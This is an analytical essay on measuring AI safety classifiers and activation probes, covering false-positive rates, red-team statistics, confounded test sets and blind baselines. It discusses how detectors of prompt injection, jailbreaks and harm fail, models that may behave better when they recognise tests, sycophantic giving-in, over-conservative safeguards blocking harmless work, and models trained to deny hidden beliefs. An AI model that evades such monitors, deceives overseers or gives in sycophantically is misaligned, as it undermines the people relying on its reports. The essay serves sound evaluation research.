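The choice of negatives can matter more than their number. When the same guardrails could read the requests as text, one of them blocked harmful requests 87 percentage points more often than ordinary benign ones, but only 22 points more often than benign ones written to look suspicious. Its FPR was therefore 65 points higher on the suspicious-looking requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Cunningham and colleagues' system, reports an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from the general exam MMLU and 26.05%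 on those from the graduate-level GPQA. A chemist could therefore be wrongly blocked much more often than an average over all users suggests. Anthropic guarded against this problem for its sleeper-agent probes by calculating the FPR separately for coding and general questions and reporting the worse result.

### Rates on real traffic

Some developers now publish results from real use. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers alongside the live system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic (a shadow deployment), and 0.05% of queries triggered a refusal. They compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system. That probably overstates the progress, because their own table gives 0.073% for a last-generation system they tested for the new paper. A version without the probe had a rate of 0.036%, so the final system's advantages were its cost and its resistance to attacks.

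These figures are flag rates, the share of all queries that the system flagged. When harmful queries are rare, a flag rate of 0.05% means that the FPR can't be much above 0.05%, but it doesn't determine precision. In a million queries, the system would flag 500. If 100 of the queries were harmful and the system caught 90, precision would be 18%. If 500 were harmful and it caught 450, precision would be 90%.

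Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives the false-positive and false-negative rates for a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action. The classifier has a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking and a slower step that reasons about each action the filter blocks.

| | FPR, 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Misses, 52 real actions that went too far | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
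|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower step removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On the 52 real dangerous actions, the likelihood ratio of a block rises from 11 to about 208. If one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, about 17% of blocks would be correct. The FPR is estimated from plenty of data, but the miss rate, also 17%, is much less certain. With only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" and advises against using the classifier to replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

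Even at an FPR of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions in a long session has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming false alarms are independent. This is tolerable in the product because the agent can usually try another approach after a block. It stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google deployed. They chose thresholds using a weighted mix of FPR and miss rate, with the most weight on false alarms on benign, non-cyber prompts. Those prompts included real user traffic with personal details removed. They also tested harmless prompts that are hard to tell from attacks, and long samples of random traffic. This is a sensible set of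 negatives, but a single weighted error can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages.

Developers can also choose to accept more false alarms. Anthropic's documentation for the model Claude Fable 5 describes the safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. The service then switches to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on one outside benchmark, ProgramBench. Those testers could not have predicted this from an average over ordinary traffic.

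### Red-team tests that find nothing

In red-teaming, people or programs try to get harmful output from a model. If every attempt fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the model's rate of harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If none of the 520 gets a harmful answer, the upper bound is 0.57%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

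The table shows how likely a model is to pass without a single harmful answer. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items.

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

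A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% and almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur also uses a likelihood ratio to compare a riskier model with one that gives harmful answers half as often. If the two are equally likely beforehand and their rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the riskier model from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to 44%. When the riskier model's rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve its odds, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence.

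Kaur correctly claims that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The comparison is odd, though, because a single harmful answer also favours the safer model. With 520 prompts, the riskier model would give about five harmful answers and the safer one between two and three. The claim also doesn't carry over to the question of whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. As Kaur points out, a failure that others can reproduce settles that question, while a clean test provides almost no evidence about it.

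All of these calculations treat the prompts as independent, and they usually aren't. Test writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 153, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. (Kaur warns that putting the corrected n into the formula is only an approximation.)

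Repeated sampling causes a similar difficulty. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four problem cases among 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five answers to each prompt. As Kaur notes, the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users.

When skilled red-teamers adapt each attempt to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. One campaign can still provide strong evidence because it acts as a detector of unsafe models, with a TPR (how often it breaks an unsafe model) and an FPR (how often it breaks an acceptable one). In Kaur's invented example, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 10%, so a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed test at a harm rate of 0.1% would need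 about 4,400 prompts to do the same. If the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure only multiplies the odds by 0.67. To estimate the TPR, testers have to run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

A count of attempts can be badly misleading, as tests of Anthropic's classifiers show. Red-teamers in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to a version without the probe and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that gets answers to all the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. If those queries were independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the success rate of about five in a million. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks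 for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

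## Test sets that can be solved without looking at the behaviour

Even a score corrected for chance can come from an irrelevant feature, such as the length of a transcript. Such features often predict the label because people who build test sets tend to take the positive and negative examples from different sources.

### How a source confound arises

Suppose the developer of the hijacking detector needs 500 hijacked transcripts and 500 harmless ones. Real hijackings are rare, so the developer pays testers to attack the agent for a week in March and keeps the transcripts in which they succeed. Harmless transcripts are plentiful, so the developer takes them from the January customer logs. Every label is correct, but the month predicts the label, as does anything else that differs between testers and customers, such as the tasks they set or the names on their accounts.

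Suppose 450 of the hijacked transcripts mention a date in March, and so do 25 of the harmless ones, because some customers were booking trips. A rule that flags any mention of March would then have a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 5% and an F1 of 0.923. The hijacking detector has the same scores, but the March rule would be useless for detecting hijacking in transcripts from April.

This is a source confound, a difference between positives and negatives that comes from how the developer collected them. It does harm when an item's source both predicts its label and leaves a trace in the item. If testers and customers had each supplied the same proportion of hijacked transcripts, knowing the source wouldn't help anyone guess the label.

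### Building a blind baseline

A blind baseline is a classifier without access to the evidence that a method is supposed to use. The evidence to withhold depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a detector recognises hijackings from the agent's actions, the baseline can have the date, the user's name and the length of the transcript, but not the actions. If the claim is that a probe detects something in a model's activations that the text doesn't reveal, the baseline can have all of the text.

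The next step is to choose features. Some are obvious to anyone who knows how the developer collected the items, like the month in the example. A word-count classifier can find others that nobody thought of. It counts how often each word j occurs in a text (x_j) and calculates a score

s = b + Σ w_j x_j

where training sets the weights w_j and the constant b so that positives tend to get high scores. A common variant, TF-IDF, multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer texts.

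Among thousands of words, some will occur only in positives by chance, so the evaluator trains the classifier on one part of the test set, often 80%, and scores it on the rest. If one author wrote several of the texts, a random split can put some of them in each part. The classifier can then learn the author's favourite words in training and use them to classify the held-out texts, so it is safer to keep all of an author's texts in the same part.

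Finally, the evaluator compares the baseline with the method on the same items and metric. A high baseline score shows that the test is confounded, but a low score rules out only the features the baseline used, and other features might still predict the labels.

### Eight tests of membership inference

The best-known example comes from research on membership inference attacks. A fair test needs members (texts from the training data) and non-members from the same source, so someone has to set aside a random part of the data before training. Outsiders rarely have such a set for a large commercial model. Researchers therefore assembled test sets afterwards. They took members from sources the developer probably used, and chose non-members that usually appeared too late to be included.

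In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built blind baselines, which had no access to the model under attack, for eight of these test sets.

| Test set | Members / non-members | Metric | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 / from 2023 onwards | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
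| BookMIA | books that GPT-3 had memorised / books published from 2023 | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | articles from before March 2020 / after August 2023 | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | papers from before July 2020 / from August 2020 | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | all earlier papers / papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | papers from February 2023 / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
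| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | old books added to the site before / after February 2019 | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The simplest baseline uses dates. On WikiMIA, it extracts every date in a passage and predicts "member" if the latest is before 2023. It misclassifies recent articles that mention only old dates, but it still reached a true positive rate of 52.3% at a false positive rate of 5%, which beat the best attack. A word-count classifier raised this to 94.7%. For the set that compares all earlier arXiv papers with one month's, the baseline extracts the years of each paper's citations and predicts "member" if none is from 2022 or later. This identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

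A word-count classifier may do well on average and still perform badly at a low false positive rate, so Das and colleagues also used a greedy search for rare words and phrases. For every phrase of up to five words, the search calculates the shares of members and non-members that contain it. It repeatedly picks the phrase with the highest ratio of member share to non-member share. The method then labels a held-out text a member if it contains any of the chosen phrases.

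This search found traces that the makers of the test sets had tried to remove. LAION-MI's captions had been selected so that a classifier could hardly separate members from non-members on average. But translation software had produced the non-member captions, and it never outputs certain characters, such as a non-breaking space, so any caption containing one was a member. Both groups in the Gutenberg set contain only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had meanwhile changed the header it adds to each book, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with ".html", and the search found the difference. Even one month made a difference on arXiv, where papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and a large computer vision conference had its deadline the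 same month.

The eight comparisons are not equally strong. On three of the test sets, the baseline leads by less than one percentage point, so it is safer to say it matched the attacks. The researchers had to recreate at least two of the sets, including Gutenberg, because the originals weren't public. On BookMIA, the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the best attack's 0.880, when they kept all of each author's books on the same side of the split. On Gutenberg, the baseline's TPR fell to 16.6% without the headers, slightly below the attack's 18.8%. Both results are still far above chance, so the test sets are confounded either way, but the claim that blind baselines beat the attacks on all eight depends partly on how BookMIA was split and whether Gutenberg's headers were kept.

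On a random split, a blind baseline should get an AUROC of 0.5, so any higher score for an attack has to come from the model. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models for which such splits exist, including those trained on the Pile or DataComp-LM. The Pile is a text collection with an official test set, and the makers of DataComp-LM drew random training pools from a larger collection. If the developer filtered the pool before training, the evaluator has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

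*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that attacks on large general-purpose models don't significantly beat random guessing as training sets grow. It cites Das and colleagues as one of three papers in support, but they showed only that the earlier successes weren't good evidence that the attacks work. They didn't run attacks on random splits, so their paper doesn't show that the attacks fail.

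### Invented users who reveal the label

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) has since used blind baselines to expose the same fault in its own safety benchmark. The benchmark contains 12,536 synthetic transcripts of agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. In 5,536 of them, the agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a tool's output. The negatives are 4,000 ordinary transcripts, 1,500 failed attacks in which the agent sees the planted instructions and refuses them, and 1,500 "hard negatives" with harmless content that looks suspicious, such as an email asking for a document to be sent to the company's own audit address.

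A language model wrote each transcript around a "world", meaning an invented user with an employer and a few contacts. Every kind of transcript in a domain was supposed to use the same pool of about 50 worlds. But the researchers started the jobs for the different kinds at the same time, and any job that started before a pool was saved to disk made its own. Only the email jobs started late enough to share a pool. In the other four domains, most worlds appeared in only one kind of transcript, so a detector could largely predict the label from the user's name and employer.

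To measure this, the researchers built a lookup that ignores everything the agent does. It finds the training transcripts with the same world as the test transcript and predicts their most common category, or "benign" if the world is new. The lookup classified 86.1% of the 1,881 test transcripts correctly, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not hijacked". Its accuracy was between 93.3% and 98.2% in the four affected domains, but only 47.7% in email, worse than the constant answer. Email works as a control because the same model wrote those transcripts under the same rules, and the shortcut disappeared once the worlds were shared.

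Careful labelling didn't prevent any of this. The researchers read 1,200 transcripts in full and found that 99.6% were labelled correctly. They recommend replacing names and addresses with placeholders that preserve each person's relation to the user, or keeping all transcripts from each world on the same side of the train-test split.

The hard negatives partly blocked another shortcut, as intended. Pinjari and Saint-Germain counted how often 26 suspicious terms, such as "security notice" and "forward all", occurred in each kind of transcript.

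| Kind of transcript | Contains at least one term | Average number of hits |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 71.0% | 2.05 |
| Failed attack | 94.7% | 2.57 |
| Hard negative | 97.3% | 1.70 |
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 0.26 |

A rule that flags any transcript containing one of these terms would have a true positive rate of 71% and a false positive rate of 24% if the only negatives were ordinary transcripts. Including the failed attacks and hard negatives raises the false positive rate to about 55%. Counting the terms is a little more useful than checking whether any appear, since successful attacks contain more of them on average than hard negatives do.

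The researchers also trained a crude classifier on six features, including the number of suspicious terms and whether the agent sent anything to an outside address. It got an F1 of 0.647, barely above the 0.613 that a detector would get by flagging every test transcript. Their conclusion that keyword shortcuts can't solve the benchmark is too strong, because none of the six features captures particular words. A classifier that counts individual words could learn two such shortcuts, since about 29% of the planted instructions name an address at one invented domain, ext-audit.com, and 75% of the hard negatives mention $5,000.

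As an automatic quality check, the researchers asked the model that wrote the transcripts to review them. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because they contained suspicious content. Deleting the rejected transcripts would have removed almost all the hard negatives and made the suspicious terms a much better guide to the label. The researchers kept the transcripts and reported the model's failure as a reviewer.

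### Leaving one dataset out

Many detectors of malicious prompts learn from a mixture of public datasets, some of which contain only attacks and some only harmless prompts. Any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A classifier can learn that corporate emails are harmless and that prompts in the style of a particular jailbreak collection are malicious. It will score well on an ordinary random split because both styles appear in the training and test sets.

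Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested for this on a benchmark of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six contained only attacks, five only harmless prompts and six a mixture. The classifiers were probes on the activations of four language models. For each dataset, Fomin trained a probe on all the others and tested it on the one left out, then calculated a single AUROC from all the scores.

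With ordinary cross-validation, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. With whole datasets left out, it had 0.912. Across the four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The false alarms are perhaps easier to appreciate. On the Enron collection of corporate emails, the probe flagged 0.8% of held-out emails when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17.4% when none were. (The two figures come from different samples of the collection.)

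The source confound may explain part of the drop, since a separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. But leaving out a dataset removes both the clues to its origin and the probe's only examples of certain kinds of attack. A probe may miss a kind of attack it has never seen even if it doesn't rely on any shortcut. When Fomin left out both datasets of plainly harmful requests instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell further, from 71.1% to 44.6%, so relevant examples clearly matter too.

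Fomin also removed 14 features that a related classifier seemed to be using as shortcuts, but the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. The AUROC of 0.912 also combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and if their scales differ, that alone can lower it.

Whatever the cause, the lower figure is the better guide for a developer whose users will send prompts from sources the detector has never seen. It is still only a rough guide, because it depends on which datasets the evaluator has, and none of them contains an attacker who adapts to the detector. Results for single datasets also vary widely. When InjecAgent's planted instructions were left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

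### Trigger words and the style of instructions

Some of the datasets in such mixtures are easy to recognise from their words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found an unusual number of "triggering cues" in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. These cues are words and phrases with openly criminal or sensitive meanings, such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". If the negatives in a test are ordinary questions, a word-count classifier can separate them from the harmful requests with a short list of such phrases.

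Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write like this. Their counts come from the two datasets, not from real attacks, so they can't establish that. A harmful word can also be legitimate evidence, because some people who want to commit a crime do ask for help in plain terms. But a test made up only of blunt harmful requests and innocent ones doesn't show whether a detector would notice a politely worded harmful request or allow a novelist's question about theft.

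AdvBench's 520 requests are also repetitive. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% are near-copies of another request in the set. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A random split will therefore put near-copies of the same request in both training and test data.

Detectors that read a model's answers can rely on style in the same way. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a TF-IDF classifier to recognise answers in which a model had complied with a harmful request. Its AUROC was 0.702 on answers from the small model distilgpt2. Of the 50 features that counted most towards "jailbroken", none was a term for anything harmful, and about a third were phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". One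 false alarm was a refusal that ended by offering the user help ("here are some resources"). The heavily weighted features for safe answers included "unfortunately" and "url_0", the latter apparently left over from data preparation.

These results come from very few jailbroken answers. Distilgpt2 produced only 16 in the setting that Luo and Gowda analysed, and Gemma produced four. The classifier's AUROC on Gemma was 0.670, but with four positives the standard error is about 0.15, so this could easily be chance. The labels came from two simple automatic judges, one that checked for refusals and one that checked for harmful or instruction-like content, so the classifier may have learned the judges' criteria instead of anything about harm.

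Luo and Gowda also trained the classifier on one model's answers and tested it on another's. After training on a small Qwen model's answers, it had an AUROC of 0.95 on a larger Qwen model's answers but 0.52 on Gemma's. This is consistent with the classifier having learned a model family's writing style, though this comparison is also uncertain because there were few positives.

### What a matching baseline establishes

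If a blind baseline scores as well as a method, the test can't be used to credit the method with the ability it claims. It doesn't follow that the method uses the same cue as the baseline. In the invented example, a detector that ignores dates and recognises hijackings can have the same TPR and FPR as the rule about March:

| | Hijacked, mentions March | Hijacked, no March | Harmless, mentions March | Harmless, no March |
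|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 450 | 50 | 25 | 475 |
| The March rule flags | 450 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| A detector that ignores dates flags | 405 | 45 | about 1 | about 24 |

Each detector flags 450 hijacked transcripts and 25 harmless ones, but they differ on the 75 transcripts where the month points to the wrong label. The March rule gets all 75 wrong, while the other detector gets about 69 right. A developer with a confounded test set can look at such exceptions first. If there are no exceptions, the developer needs new transcripts.

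Das and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the attacks rely on features of the data. In one place they say they can't rule it out, and in another they say the attacks do exploit such features, only less well than they could. They also call the attacks "worse than chance" because they lose to a blind baseline. The scores support only the first, more cautious claim. A word-count classifier learns from labelled members and non-members of the same test set. This gives it a considerable advantage over an attack that has only the model's probabilities, so losing to it doesn't show that an attack found nothing.

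They also describe another team's experiment, which gives better evidence. That team kept the members the same and chose non-members from later and later periods, and the attacks scored better as the time gap widened. This makes sense for attacks that rely on loss, since a model usually has a higher loss on text about events after its training, whether or not it memorised anything.

The most direct test is to change the cue and leave the rest of the item alone. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, did this with language models trained to reject planted instructions. They inserted a word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into harmless prompts. As a control, they inserted a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. The attack words raised false refusals by up to 50%, and the control words didn't.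 Since the prompts remained harmless, the attack words themselves must have caused the extra refusals.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of position in a similar way, by putting two harmless questions from the MMLU exam in one prompt. Llama-3 with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the questions when they came first and 90% when they came second. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%. The defended model had apparently learned to reject whatever came second, because the malicious instruction in attack examples often comes late in the prompt.

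## Probes of internal activations compared with text-only baselines

A probe takes a model's activations as its input instead of words. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Each layer produces one list of them for every token, and in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, each list contains 8,192 numbers. To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, chooses a layer, and saves one list per text, often the one for the last token or the average over all tokens. The probe's score has the same form as the word-count classifier's:

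s = b + Σ w_j a_j

Here a_j is the jth number in the list, in place of a word count. Training the probe doesn't change the model itself.

A probe can score highly without detecting the property it's named after, because activations also carry information about language, topic, length and format. Suppose one activation is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and another is 3 for requests that begin "How to" and −3 for all others. In the training data, every harmful request begins "How to" and no harmless one does. Common training methods favour small weights, and here they give the two activations weights in the ratio 1 to 3. Harm then contributes 1 or −1 to the score, and the opening words contribute 9 or −9. The probe correctly classifies any request that follows this pattern, but it flags "How to bake bread", which scores 8, and misses a harmful request with a different opening,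 which scores −8. These errors don't show that the model lacks the concept of harm, because the first activation separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly.

A model computes its activations on a prompt from the prompt's text, so a good enough reader of that text could detect anything a probe can. A text-only baseline shows whether a method as simple as counting words would have been enough. Lie detection is different because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, which the text may not reveal.

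### Harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined probes for harmful prompts on seven open-weight models. They first reproduced the high accuracy reported for such probes. They trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of ordinary ones, and it was always more than 98% accurate on held-out items from the same two sets. They then gave the same data to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that compares how often each word or short phrase occurs in harmful and harmless texts. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Even a probe on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, was between 94% and 98% accurate on the three models on which they tested this.

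Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The accuracy of the Gemma-3-4b probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions fell from 98.8% to 7.5% on HarmBench. All of HarmBench's requests are harmful, so 7.5% is the true positive rate. On Dolly, a set of harmless requests, the same probe was 90.6% accurate, so its false positive rate was 9.4%. It flagged harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. Combining Dolly with either HarmBench or AdvBench gives a balanced accuracy between 45% and 64% for every model and training set they tried.

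This is a severe test, because each probe was trained on only one harmful dataset. In Fomin's experiment, where probes were trained on many datasets, the AUROC on datasets left out of training was still 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy can also fall because unfamiliar prompts all get lower scores, even when the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. An AUROC would have helped to distinguish this shift in scores from a failure to rank the prompts correctly.

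The third experiment changed the meaning of the harmful requests but kept their form. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites (8% to 37% accuracy). GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to remove the sentence pattern too. The table shows the false alarms for probes trained with Alpaca, another set of ordinary requests, as the harmless examples.

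| Probe on | Source of the requests | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The false alarms on the rewrites are good evidence that the probes relied heavily on something other than harm. The drop after paraphrasing is weaker evidence that they relied on the sentence pattern. The probes tended to call any unfamiliar text benign, including most harmful requests in new datasets, so the drop could have occurred because paraphrasing makes text less familiar. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to paraphrase harmful requests too and check that the probes still flagged them. The rewriting instructions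 also asked for harmless words that sound or look like the originals, so some rewrites are odd sentences that no user would write.

Individual words also affected the probes' results. On the safe prompts from XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes had false positive rates between 40% and 80%.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. Without any training on the datasets, the models were right on at least 99.8% of the ordinary requests and 96.5% of the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but they asked only about prompts in the original datasets, where openly criminal wording makes the harmful prompts easy to recognize. Asking about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

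### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluators worry about it because a model might behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages, but these differ in many ways besides their purpose. For example, many benchmark questions are multiple-choice, and few users write that way.

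Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a two-by-two design to separate purpose from format in tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The test questions in benchmark format came from MMLU and two similar exams. The casual test items were opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. The user requests were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, matched in length to the exam questions. For the fourth group, a language model rewrote the ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as evaluations.

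| Training | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | User request, casual format | User request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions against casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups (paired training) | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

This crossed design separates the effects of the two factors. For the first probe, going from a user request to a test item in the same format raises the rate by about 2 percentage points on average, while going from casual to benchmark format raises it by 97. After paired training, going from a request to a test item raises the rate by 96 points, and changing the format raises it by 3. The first probe classified almost none of the user requests as evaluations when they were only rewritten in an academic tone, so formal language was not the cue.

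The first row shows convincingly that the usual training data produces a format detector. It is harder to accept Devbunova's reading of the second row, that paired training lets a probe learn the real distinction. Every user request in the design originally came from ShareGPT, and none of the test items did, so a probe that recognises the topics of ShareGPT messages could get all four groups right. Lengths matched only in the main comparison, and the opening lines from MuTual were shorter than everything else. The paired probe also classified all of these opening lines as evaluations, though it's hard to see what would identify one as part of a test once the rest of the exercise is gone.

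A word-count classifier trained and tested on the same four groups would show how much of the 7.2% the source alone can explain. Another of Devbunova's results already suggests that the source explains some of it. Neither probe classified any of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as an evaluation. Devbunova concludes that these probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors. Those prompts are test items from benchmarks that were not in the training data, so the result also suggests that paired training didn't produce a general detector of tests.

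### Where word counts come close

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tests whether a model gives in under pressure. A user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the model disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's completely incorrect." The model's next answer counts as sycophantic if it abandons the earlier position. The researchers balanced the average length of the two classes and trained probes and a word-count classifier.

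| Model | Kind of claim | Word counts (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues put the gap at 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. Each test set had only about 100 answers, so the smallest gap could easily be due to chance, even after averaging over five random splits.

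The close match isn't surprising, because the wording of an answer can show whether the assistant gave in. In one example, Gemma gives in with "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies." In another, it holds its position with "Okay, I understand you disagree." A language model had also cut each answer down to the part that best showed whether the assistant gave in, which removed most of the other words.

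These words are legitimate evidence of sycophancy, unlike the month in which a transcript was collected, because giving in largely consists of saying such things. A developer who only wants to find sycophantic answers of this kind could count words instead of training a probe. The baseline is a bigger problem for claims about how a model represents sycophancy internally, since a probe could score 0.98 by detecting apologies. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly rely on surface features, but say that the probes, especially on Llama, must also capture something that the text doesn't contain. The comparison shows only that the probes capture something beyond word counts, which ignore word order and most of the context.

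### Where a probe clearly wins

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The best probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of about 0.92. A word-count classifier trained on the same examples did far worse.

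Some of that gap comes from how McKenzie and colleagues built the training data. GPT-4o's first examples signalled the stakes with a few obvious words, so they changed the procedure and removed examples in which words like "minor" and "trivial" gave the answer away. This was sensible, but it also removed much of what a word-count classifier could learn. The comparison shows that the probe transfers better from synthetic to outside data, but establishing whether the six test sets are free of word cues would require training a word-count classifier on part of each one.

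A probe that outperforms a word-count baseline may still rely on particular words. One harmless test prompt described someone using the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. The probe classified it as high-stakes, but changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency". It also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

A stronger text-only baseline is a language model prompted to read the conversation and judge whether it is high-stakes. When used this way, Llama-3.3-70B had a higher mean AUROC than the probe on its own activations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. But the probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation if the developer is already running the model, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend it as a first filter, where more false alarms are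 acceptable.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Lie detection seems the most promising use of probes, since the text of a good lie may contain no sign that it is false. The usual test tells a model to lie, which leaves an obvious clue in the prompt. In *Did you lie?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared such lies with lies that a model had learned in training. They built 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours, which the models state openly in their written reasoning but deny when a user asks directly. One model assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender.

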